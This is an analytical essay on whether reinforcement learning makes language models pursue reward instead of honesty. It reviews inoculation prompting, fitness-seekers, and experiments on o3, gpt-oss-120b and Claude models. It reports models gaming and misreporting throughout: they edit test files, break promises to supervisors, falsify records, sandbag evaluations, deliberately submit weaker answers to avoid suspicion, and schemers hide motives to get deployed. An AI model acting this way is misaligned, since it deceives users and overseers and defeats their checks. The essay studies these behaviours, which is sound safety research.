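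Training might also change the AI's beliefs without changing its goal. If a well-meaning coding assistant keeps losing points for refusing to hard-code an answer to a faulty test, it may conclude that its developers want hard-coded answers. It would then cheat as often as a reward-seeker, but it might stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want hard-coded answers.

### More accurate grading

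Better grading can reverse the result. If the grader preferred the honest answer in 20 of the 30 cases and the believable one in 10, honesty would lead by about 66 bits. Methods that use AI to help people grade more accurately, known as "scalable oversight", would need to achieve an improvement of roughly this size.

A harder competitor is "be honest unless the grader won't notice". Suppose the grader catches 29 of the 30 false answers. Honesty now easily beats "say what the user will believe", but the goal with the exception has a 6.6-bit advantage over honesty, before counting the bits needed to describe the exception, because it predicts the grader's one mistake. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, honesty is still ahead after 1,000 answers. After a million answers at the same error rate, the grader has missed 1,000 false answers, and the 6.6-bit advantage has grown to about 6,600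 bits, far more than the 20 needed to describe the exception. So a longer training run may need a more accurate grader.

Byrnes therefore doesn't expect better monitoring to solve the problem for agents that plan. Imperfect monitoring rewards the AI more consistently for following the rules unless it can get away with breaking them than for always following them. He also thinks that setting traps and punishing the AI for falling for them doesn't help much. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes has learned which attempts fail but still wants to leave, so he won't stay in his cell when a riot has left the gates open and the guards dead.

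*What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests two ways to make a critic less likely to value reward itself. Designers could keep the AI from learning about reward, training and the people who grade it, or they could teach it good values early and then stop training the critic. The first is difficult with a model that has read a lot about AI training. The calculation gives more support to the second. After 100 answers with the same 3% rate of mistakes, the believable goal leads by only about 20 bits, which a simpler description of honesty or a head start from pretraining could outweigh. But the critic would then have to handle later tasks with what it learned from the early ones.

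### Changing the instructions to match the grades

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions to fit the grader's feedback when the feedback is too hard to fix (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). For example, if a test suite accepts code that returns stored outputs, the designers add a sentence to the training prompt saying that the code only has to pass the given tests. A model that returns stored outputs is then doing what the prompt asked, so earning a high score this way no longer conflicts with the goal of following instructions. The designers remove the added sentence when they deploy the model.

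In the calculation, the 30 answers that counted against the intended goal now fit it, so its 199-bit disadvantage disappears. This works for a goal of following instructions, but less well for honesty itself, because a model that tells users falsehoods on request is still telling them falsehoods.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

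In an experiment close to the honesty example, they also trained a model to praise users and confirm their answers to mathematics problems, using data in which the users were always right. "Agree if the user is right" and "agree with the user" fitted those data equally well, and ordinary training made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers. Prompts telling it that the user was correct reduced this, but their effect depended heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

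The results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time while the extra sentence was in the prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat under an ordinary prompt became more willing to do harm in unrelated situations, such as framing a colleague. When the prompt called the cheating acceptable, models also learned to cheat, but they scored about as well in those unrelated situations as models that had never learned to. However, the paper mentions another replication, on different models, that found no measurable benefit.

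They then tried to teach the same message in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. Changing what a model says about reward hacking is evidently not enough to control what it learns from being rewarded for it.

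Even when inoculation works, the model may still have learned the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back in models trained on insecure code, and that even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts also brought it back if they resembled the inoculation prompt, including ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, which are both closer to how companies train models with reinforcement learning.

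*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English sentence with an invented token that users can't type. In one model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier version of the method and 0.1% of the time after theirs. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deletes it. The method failed on sycophancy, the behaviour most like telling users what they will believe. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

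An inoculated reward-seeker would also follow the extra instruction, since doing so scores well. So inoculation can remove reward's advantage over following instructions, but it can't make the data favour following instructions. Something other than the grades then has to determine which goal the AI learns.

### Reward's own competitors

Similarly, training may not favour reward over things that closely track it. Suppose that whenever the coding assistant's reward is high, the tests have passed, the rating model approves, a log file records a high number, and the company later deploys the model. An AI could want any of these and score equally well. Each goal would predict all 1,000 grades, so the grades would not provide even one bit of evidence for one goal over another.

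Mallen analyses such cases with a diagram of causes and effects. The assistant's actions affect the tests and the rating, these determine the reward, and the reward changes the network. The changed network then determines which motives influence the assistant in deployment. Training favours a motive if acting on it makes that motive more influential later. For example, if an AI wanted a high number in the log file, editing the file wouldn't strengthen that motive, because the edit wouldn't affect how training changes the network. But if the AI couldn't edit the file, it would have to pass the tests to raise the logged number, which would also raise the real reward. Training would then strengthen its interest in the log file just as it would strengthen an interest in reward.

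Training can easily eliminate some of the goals that compete with reward. If the tests contain errors, an assistant that wants to pass only the correct ones will score lower than one that wants a high score. At 6.6 bits each, 30 such episodes would put the goal of passing the correct tests 199 bits behind reward, the same gap that separated honesty from the believable goal. Designers can produce episodes that favour reward much more easily than episodes that favour honesty, because they control the graders.

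This favours reward over goals that come earlier in the causal chain, such as passing the tests, but not over goals that are as close to the update as reward is, or closer.

### Fitness-seekers

Mallen calls the family of closest competitors "fitness-seekers". In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), he describes three main kinds of AI that want either influence in deployment or something that leads to it almost directly.

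The usual reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. Mallen points out that an episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward, need not be a single conversation. If the coding assistant writes a function and then gets a separate reward for honestly reporting the function's flaws, the writing and the reporting are different episodes. An AI that cared only about the reporting reward would have no reason to protect its reward for the writing.

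A second kind of AI wants a high return on each action. In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm strengthens an action at time t in proportion to the discounted sum of the rewards that come after it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language models usually get one reward, at the end of an episode. Suppose the assistant plans, writes and checks its code, then receives a reward of 1.8, and the discount factor γ is 1. The rewards along the way are 0, so the return on every action is 1.8, the same as the reward on the episode. An AI that wanted high return would behave the same as one that wanted high reward on the episode, so this training could not favour one goal over the other, however long it ran.

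Reward and its close neighbours differ if designers score actions separately. Suppose an assistant chooses between a careful plan and an impressive one, then writes the code. A reviewer scores the plan and the code, and each score counts only towards the step that produced it. A final test score counts towards both steps.

| Plan | Score for the plan | Score for the code | Final test score | Return on planning | Total for the episode |
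|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Impressive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

An AI that wanted the highest total would choose the careful plan. But the algorithm strengthens planning according to the return assigned to planning, so training favours the impressive plan and an AI that wants return on the action. Mallen suggests that designers could use separate scores like these to produce this kind of AI on purpose. It could also happen by accident, because many algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, and these limits can give different actions slightly different incentives.

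The third kind wants to influence what the AI does in deployment, whether or not this brings reward. It behaves differently from the other two when developers test a model before release. Suppose they offer the model a high reward for some harmful act, intending to retrain any model that accepts. In theory, a reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would refuse, hide its motives and be deployed. If developers use such tests to decide which models to keep, training and selection together favour influence-seekers over reward-seekers, even though reinforcement learning alone might not.

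The limits on updates can also favour influence. Once an action has reached the limit, a higher return no longer makes it more likely. Training then favours an AI that wants only to be strengthened over one that takes large risks for a very high return. Mallen thinks an AI could also adapt to the limit by caring less and less about each further increase in return.

Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), add another competing goal, which is to get reward on other episodes as well as the current one. They argue that pretraining may encourage this goal, because human writing tends to refer to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that thinks of itself this way might want every copy to score well. When each episode is scored separately and no copy can affect another's score, this goal produces the same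 behaviour as wanting reward only on the current episode.

Mallen concludes that "among fitness seekers, reward seekers aren't particularly privileged". People usually expect reward-seeking because the goal is simple, applies to every task, and doesn't require the AI to reason about some further purpose. He argues that these reasons apply about equally well to other fitness seekers. An interest in being selected may even arise in more ways than an interest in reward. For example, a schemer that never has to do anything in training except get selected might gradually lose its original purpose and keep only the interest in being selected.

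This weakens the claim that reward is the easier goal, but less than it may seem. The grading errors favour all fitness-seekers over an honest AI, so training could be more likely to produce some fitness-seeker than an honest AI, while being unlikely to produce any particular one. Which one it produces might not matter to a designer who only wants an AI that tries hard to score well on ordinary tasks, but it does matter to a designer who plans to control the AI through its reward, because an AI that wants deployment might turn the reward down.

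### From the button to the memory register

Byrnes's reward button has the same problem. Pressing it sends a current down a wire, the current changes a number in a memory register, and the training program reads the number. The AI might also watch videos of people pressing the button. Any of these could become the AI's goal, and an experimenter could make one happen without the others.

| Possible goal | How to separate it from the next one | What training then favours |
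|---|---|---|
| Seeing a video of a press | Play a recording when nobody presses | A real press |
| A press of the button | Press the button with the wire disconnected | Current in the wire |
| Current in the wire | Send current while the register is switched off | The number in the register |

Whenever training separates two links, so that one occurs without the other, it favours the link closer to the update, because the update uses only the number that finally arrives. An experimenter can use this to teach the AI that a video is worthless. The same method can't teach it to prefer the button to the wire, because when the two differ, the reward depends on the wire. If the AI values the button rather than the wire, either training never separated the two or the AI learned to value the button first.

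One objection is that this makes the plan very delicate, because designers would need an agent smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to discover how the button works. A rather dull agent would be satisfied by a video of the button, a somewhat smarter one would want the real button pressed, and one slightly smarter still would notice the wire and follow it to the register.

Byrnes doesn't think the AI's intelligence determines where it stops. The AI would lose interest in videos, as it would in other red buttons, after they disappointed it, but understanding the wire is different from having been rewarded by it. The AI could know all about wiring and have plenty of spare buttons, yet still think that pressing this particular button is the best thing in the world. From its point of view, shorting the wire would destroy what it loves and then brainwash it into no longer caring.

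Someone pressing the objection further could point to people. Most people care about real events and not just their own feelings, but perhaps that concern came from evolution rather than from a lifetime of rewards. An agent that dies from its first mistake can't learn from it, yet evolution can still produce later generations that avoid it. On this view, an AI has to get its concern for the outside world from its design or from imitation, and reinforcement learning alone will keep drawing it towards the register. Byrnes replies that evolution works partly through reinforcement learning. Fear of heights, for instance, is an inborn source of negative reward from which people learn flexible ways to stay away from cliffs.

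Both sides agree that an AI that had once shorted the wire would want to do it again. They disagree about whether an AI that had never done it would want to try, and the training data can't settle this because they include no attempts. For a language model, pretraining is a form of imitation, so it could supply the outside source of concern that the objection says is missing. But human writing contains much about caring for other people and very little about valuing a button for its own sake, so pretraining probably helps with training in human values more than it helps with Byrnes's plan.

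### Many habits in place of one goal

All these comparisons assume that a single goal explains the AI's behaviour. The AI may instead have a collection of habits, which Mallen calls a kludge. It might hard-code answers when a test looks faulty, flatter the rating model in the written reply, and merge customer lists properly the rest of the time. If each habit appeared in the right situations, the AI would score as well as any reward-seeker. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026) puts it, all the optimal motives produce the same behaviour in training and differ only afterwards.

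Mallen doubts a very fragmented patchwork mainly because it performs badly on new tasks. Suppose the assistant has no habit that fits an unfamiliar grader, but knows what the grader will probably reward. Acting on that knowledge earns a high score, so training strengthens the general tendency to act on it. He compares this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising every passage.

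Whether a general goal of scoring well takes fewer bits than separate habits depends on how much it helps with each task. Suppose each kind of task needs its own 10-bit habit, while the general goal takes 80 bits once, plus 3 bits per kind of task to work out what the grader rewards. With 11 kinds of task, the habits take 110 bits and the general goal takes 113. With 12, the habits take 120 and the general goal takes 116, and its advantage grows with each further kind. But if the AI needs the full 10 bits per kind of task to work out what the grader rewards, the general goal always takes 80 bits more than the habits.

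*Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it starts out very improbable. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, this depends on whether what the AI learns in one environment carries over to others. The comment also suggests that thinking about reward may prevail over habit because it improves faster, even if it is no better at first. Nobody has shown that real training runs are varied enough for reward-seeking to dominate. Mallen thinks it quite possible that they aren't, since developers may use only a few kinds of grader, and one motive for each would then be enough.

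What a model learns also depends on where its training starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how strategies that a model happens to try early earn reward, become more common, and so earn still more. Two models with the same rewards can therefore end up with different strategies. A language model that begins by imitating helpful people could keep good habits that training would not favour from a neutral starting point.

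In a patchwork, training on the 30 misgraded answers could add an exception to honesty instead of replacing it with another goal. Suppose all 30 answers concern popular medical myths. "Be honest, except about medical myths" might take 20 more bits than plain honesty, but it would fit the grades 199 bits better. "Be honest, except when the user won't notice" might take about as many bits and fit equally well. An AI with the first exception would mislead people about vitamins and colds, while an AI with the second would lie about anything it expected to get away with.

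## What experiments show about language models and reward

A model whose goal is to score well behaves like a model whose goal is to help, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too. They mainly studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, testing it at several stages of its reinforcement learning.

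In these experiments, a model counts as more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A result holds only for the kind of task tested. For example, a model might rely on what usually satisfies people in ordinary chat, but think hard about graders when a programming task resembles its training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

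Højmark and colleagues used the simplest way to change a model's beliefs, which is to put the new information in the prompt. They told models that a grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The models leaned towards the grader's preference, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt. With gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model, adding one line that got the model thinking about the evaluation turned gaps of 19 and 40 percentage points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

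The main experiments therefore used synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote thousands of memos, news articles, transcripts and papers about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The researchers then trained the model being studied to predict this text, much as in pretraining. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (words and pieces of words), for each belief. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI responding to it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

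If a model is taught only about the grader and then starts using double quotes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have concluded that users like them too. Something similar happened in an early experiment with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning about invented European Union rules on coding style, the model reasoned that leadership would want to comply and followed them.

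To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. One copy learned that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. A model that serves users should then use single quotes in the first case and double quotes in the second, while a reward-seeker should do the opposite. The researchers measured the difference as

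$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1 - p_2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are how often two copies of the model use double quotes. The first copy believes the grader wants them, and the second believes users do. Each term is the logarithm of the odds. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Using odds avoids a problem with rates near 0 or 100%, which have little room to move further. For example, a model that already uses double quotes 95% of the time can increase that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

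### What happened to o3

A test of promise-keeping gave the result that bears most directly on human values. The model has to complete a programming task with a file-editing tool, but to get the necessary permissions it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then either admit that it can't finish or break its promise.

The researchers tested two checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved early and late in training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

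| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint.

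The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so learning that leadership wanted honesty had little effect on it. When it learned that the grader wanted honesty, it kept 91% of its promises, so it had not lost the ability to keep them. The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this was because both sets contained a lot about honesty.

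A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

At four checkpoints, the researchers also tested three choices of coding style: which quotation marks to use, how to build lists, and how to handle errors. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and compared those three with each other as a control. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to favour the grader increased during training in all three comparisons that included it, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less.

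The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise-keeping environment, but weak on a set of ordinary programming exercises, where the estimated probability of any increase was between 0.60 and 0.81. On a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

These style results by themselves are weak evidence about values, because a kind and honest assistant has no moral reason to prefer the quotation marks that users like over the ones a grader likes. But they do show that reinforcement learning made o3 attend more to its grader, which helps explain the honesty results. The honesty results cover only two checkpoints and two environments.

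### Other explanations for the increase

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the late checkpoint was just better at using information from the documents. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the documents about equally well. But later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while working, even when their reasoning had not grown longer. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on ten of the evaluations, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

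To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the model had correctly recalled what one of the parties wanted. The increase remained, with an estimated probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison with the grader. However, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early samples on each of those ten evaluations, so the check is weaker than that probability suggests.

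On a milder reading of the results, o3 may often have followed the grader because the grader was what came to mind, without weighing its preferences against those of users or leadership. In its written reasoning, o3 hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted, and mentioned the grader's preferences far more often. In one transcript, however, it did recall that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

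Both readings count as reward-seeking under the study's definition, but they may call for different remedies. Reminding a model of what people want might help if its reasoning left that out, but would do little if the model had already considered it and still aimed to satisfy the grader instead.

### How far the belief test can be trusted

To check that the test could identify a model's aim, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified all three aims. When the grader and users swapped preferences about list style, the grader-pleasing model's choices shifted by 81 percentage points towards the grader's preference.

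The user-pleasing model did less well on the other three evaluations, where it still favoured the grader slightly, though less than the original model had. The researchers attribute this to how they trained the model rather than to the test, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had to overcome that.

The test also works only if models believe the planted documents. A reader of Højmark and colleagues' LessWrong post asks whether it works only because developers haven't yet trained on such measurements, which might teach models to distrust planted documents. The researchers scanned about 80,000 samples of reasoning for signs of doubt and confirmed only one case of a model wondering whether the planted information might be misleading. That is reassuring about these models, but the scan could detect only doubts the models put into words.

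Finding no reward-seeking would be harder to interpret than finding it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a poor set-up could make a model appear indifferent to its grader. Their evidence that reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

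The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results show what capabilities training did to the model before OpenAI tried to correct it. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. A schemer that cared about its grader only while the grader had power over it could produce the same 87% and 9%. The o3 results therefore support the claim that training makes models act on what they think will be rewarded, but they don't show that reward became o3's final goal.

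### Rewarding models for cheating

A model can cheat without thinking about a grader, but rewarding it for cheating may still make it care more about graders. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks where the reward depended only on unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then ran their belief test on these models and on the original versions.

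The average shift towards the grader's preferred list style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than editing tests.

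This is better causal evidence than the o3 checkpoints provide, because the researchers could compare each model with a version that hadn't had this training. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. That would take a third version, trained on the same tasks with tests it couldn't edit.

The o3 run suggests that a model can learn to seek reward without cheating successfully. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, report that the rate of successful reward hacking they observed stayed very low throughout the part of training they studied, but the pull towards the grader still increased. A grader that is hard to fool may therefore be no protection against reward-seeking, because anticipating what it checks is useful even when the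 model can satisfy it only by doing the work.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found evidence, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that rewarding models for unintended behaviour such as cheating can also make them misaligned more broadly, in situations unlike those in training. Denison and colleagues (2024) had already explored how models might progress from simpler forms of gaming to tampering with their own reward. However, when Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations on o3, they found no misaligned answers. They also found no sign of o3 adopting a villainous persona, even when it lied or falsified records.

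Broad misalignment is evidence against the idea that rewarding whatever scores well will produce an AI that wants only reward. Such an AI would have no reason to cause harm that didn't raise its score. If training on cheating also makes a model willing to frame a colleague, as in Jose and Stastny's experiments, the model has learned something besides an interest in its score. It may have learned what sort of character cheats, an idea it would get from human writing, and that character is neither a dependable reward-seeker nor a kind assistant. Inoculation prompting can weaken the association between cheating and this character in some models, but it is unreliable, as the previous section described.

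### What models write and think about graders

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can also check these steps for signs of an interest in reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. For example, a model playing an airline's record-keeper is metagaming if it reasons about how the exercise will be scored.

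This kind of reasoning increased during o3's capabilities training, on both difficult engineering tasks and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, o3 explicitly remarked that it was in such a test in 20.6% of samples, up from 2%, although it had not trained on alignment tasks. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. It developed a private vocabulary for oversight, including "watchers" and "scoreboard", which the researchers could identify only by reading many transcripts.

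Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In the test where o3 could falsify records, its reasoning stayed about the same length while the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily.

Incentives strongly affected how much o3 reasoned about evaluations. In another test, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluations increased over training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would stop deployment, this reasoning did not increase. This suggests that o3 thought about evaluations when doing so affected what it should do, as we would expect if this were a useful skill, so the increase needn't mean that o3 cared more about its score.

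More thinking about reward also didn't lead directly to worse behaviour. In one test, o3 could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. It considered a growing range of theories about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The model's motives are hard to infer from the transcripts. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a co-author describes the reasoning as so winding and idiosyncratic that it fits many incompatible explanations of why the model acted. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay sceptical of the transcripts, encourages readers to look at them for themselves. A sentence such as "we only care about grade for this conversation" sounds like a statement of a goal. But o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and it could have learned to write such sentences because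 they came before successful answers.

Højmark and colleagues collect similar examples from newer models, drawn from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their work to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

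The finding on Claude Fable 5 is the most informative because it involved an intervention. The model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it score well. In terms of the earlier example with two weights, a prediction about the score was present and influenced behaviour, and training would tend to strengthen it.

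METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The exploits plainly targeted the test suite, but it is unclear whether the model's goal was a good score or just a finished task, the same question that has divided Turner and his critics.

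Explicit reasoning about graders appears to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample from ChatGPT. A reward-seeker would produce low figures like these if it stopped thinking about graders after training, or if it stopped writing such thoughts down. So would a model that had never cared much about graders outside tasks that resembled its training.

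### Whether trained values last

The o3 checkpoints show how a model develops without training to behave well. Companies do train their models to behave well, so the comparison between reward and human values also depends on how much this training changes a model and whether the change lasts through later reinforcement learning.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late o3 checkpoint with the model that OpenAI eventually released:

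| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records under pressure | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid consequences | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The first row looks like a success for alignment training. The model almost stopped both falsifying records and talking about how the exercise would be scored. The researchers think it may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write its reasoning down, and they were still working on how to tell which. The second row is a bad result under either explanation. In a third test, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

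Højmark and colleagues suggest a reason why alignment training might leave reward-seeking in place. When a model loses reward for breaking a promise, training can make it care about promises or teach it that this kind of exercise rewards keeping them. The second is a smaller change for a model that already reasons about what exercises reward. They cite some support from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

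If that is right, the order of training matters a lot. Honesty training might work much better on a model that has not yet learned to think about graders, as the earlier argument about a head start from pretraining would predict. But companies would have to preserve the trained values through later capabilities training.

The limited direct evidence on whether the effects of safety training survive further capabilities training isn't encouraging. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader quotes OpenAI's observation that reasoning about the reward process also increased when safety-trained models received more capabilities training. OpenAI had not investigated this in depth. The observation concerns what the models wrote, so they might have stayed honest even as they thought more about reward. In the toy environment, the released version of o3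 scored lower than the two checkpoints taken before safety training, so that training probably reduced the tendency somewhat.

Finished models also differ from one another. In the belief test, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 points towards the grader, while the original Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 2. Kimi's small shift is some evidence that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model try to satisfy its grader. That evidence is weaker because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little bearing on a model that another company trained.

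Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Results like this make it hard to argue that training on graded tasks always destroys good conduct, but they are weaker evidence about the motives behind that conduct. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the methods used for the previous Opus model could miss reasoning that never appears in the text and underestimate how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. The evaluators were also largely models from the same family, so they may share its assumptions. The essay says these problems make some of the system card's conclusions too confident but don't show that the model is unsafe.

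Researchers could give a model a test like the promise-keeping one before and after character training, and again after further reinforcement learning. This could show whether the model's honesty had come to depend less on the grader and whether that change lasted.

### Training the same model towards different targets

Højmark and colleagues built three models to check their method, and these allow a rough comparison between targets. All three started from gpt-oss-120b and learned from almost the same amount of text (33.74 to 33.86 million tokens). For each one, the researchers collected examples in which gpt-oss-120b had followed one party's wishes over the others', rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared as a goal of its own, and trained a copy on the result.

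| Trained to please | Names this target when asked | Acts for this target in new conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

Each figure for actions comes from only 54 samples, so the differences between them mean very little. If an automated grader's approval were an unusually easy goal to train into a model, the model trained to seek it should have stood out in its actions, and it didn't. It did better than the user-pleasing model when asked about its goal and in most of the belief tests, but the leadership-pleasing model did well in those too.

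The researchers' explanation for the weaker user-pleasing model is a habit from before this training, and has little to do with how simple each goal is. Earlier versions often cited a ranking that puts OpenAI's policies above users' requests, an idea absent from the new training examples. Training a model to please the grader or leadership fit this habit, while training it to please users went against it. More varied examples and longer training narrowed the gap. What gpt-oss-120b had already learned therefore seems to have mattered more than any special advantage of reward, roughly as the third position would predict.

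None of the three goals, including the preference for the grader, was especially durable. Training on the documents about coding style, which took only 20 million tokens of text on things like quotation marks and list styles, considerably reduced the share of actions that matched the trained target, to between 37% and 46%. Each model still favoured its target about three times as often as either alternative.

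This comparison shows that people can train models to take an interest in either graders or users, by similar means and with broadly similar success. Because the models learned by imitating examples and received no reward, it can't show which interest reinforcement learning would favour, though the o3 results suggest an interest in graders. Pleasing users is also very different from being honest or kind, since users can like things that are false.

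A closer test would give two copies of one model the same reinforcement learning tasks. For one copy, the experimenters would vary what the grader rewards, so only a model that attended to the grader could keep scoring well. They would reward the other copy for honesty throughout, even when a lie looked convincing. They would then change both copies' beliefs about the grader and see which copy kept pursuing its goal.

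## Whether a reliable reward-seeker would be useful

If engineers could reliably make reward an AI's goal, the AI would care about its work only as a way to earn reward. So the amount of useful work they got from it would depend mainly on how well they could check the results.

### The billion-dollar task

*Reward button alignment* describes an ambitious use for such an AI. Someone gives it a bank account containing $100,000, tells it to make money, and promises to press the reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. They will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, to look for law-breaking or other "funny business". They alone decide what counts, so the AI should ask in advance if it isn't sure.

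The person doesn't need to be skilled at supervising AIs. Lawyers and accountants can do the checking, and the extra year gives the police or an angry public time to expose anything they miss. Byrnes thinks people could automate the economy this way and make trillions of dollars, until an AI became capable of seizing control.

The checking matters because the AI will choose fraud whenever fraud gives it a better chance of a press. Suppose honest business has a 20% chance of reaching a billion dollars and fraud has a 60% chance. If investigators catch four frauds out of five, fraud leads to a press only 12% of the time, so the AI does honest business. If they catch only half, fraud leads to a press 30% of the time, so the AI commits fraud. Harder tasks require better checking. If honest business had only a 2% chance and fraud still had 60%, investigators would have to catch about 97% of frauds.

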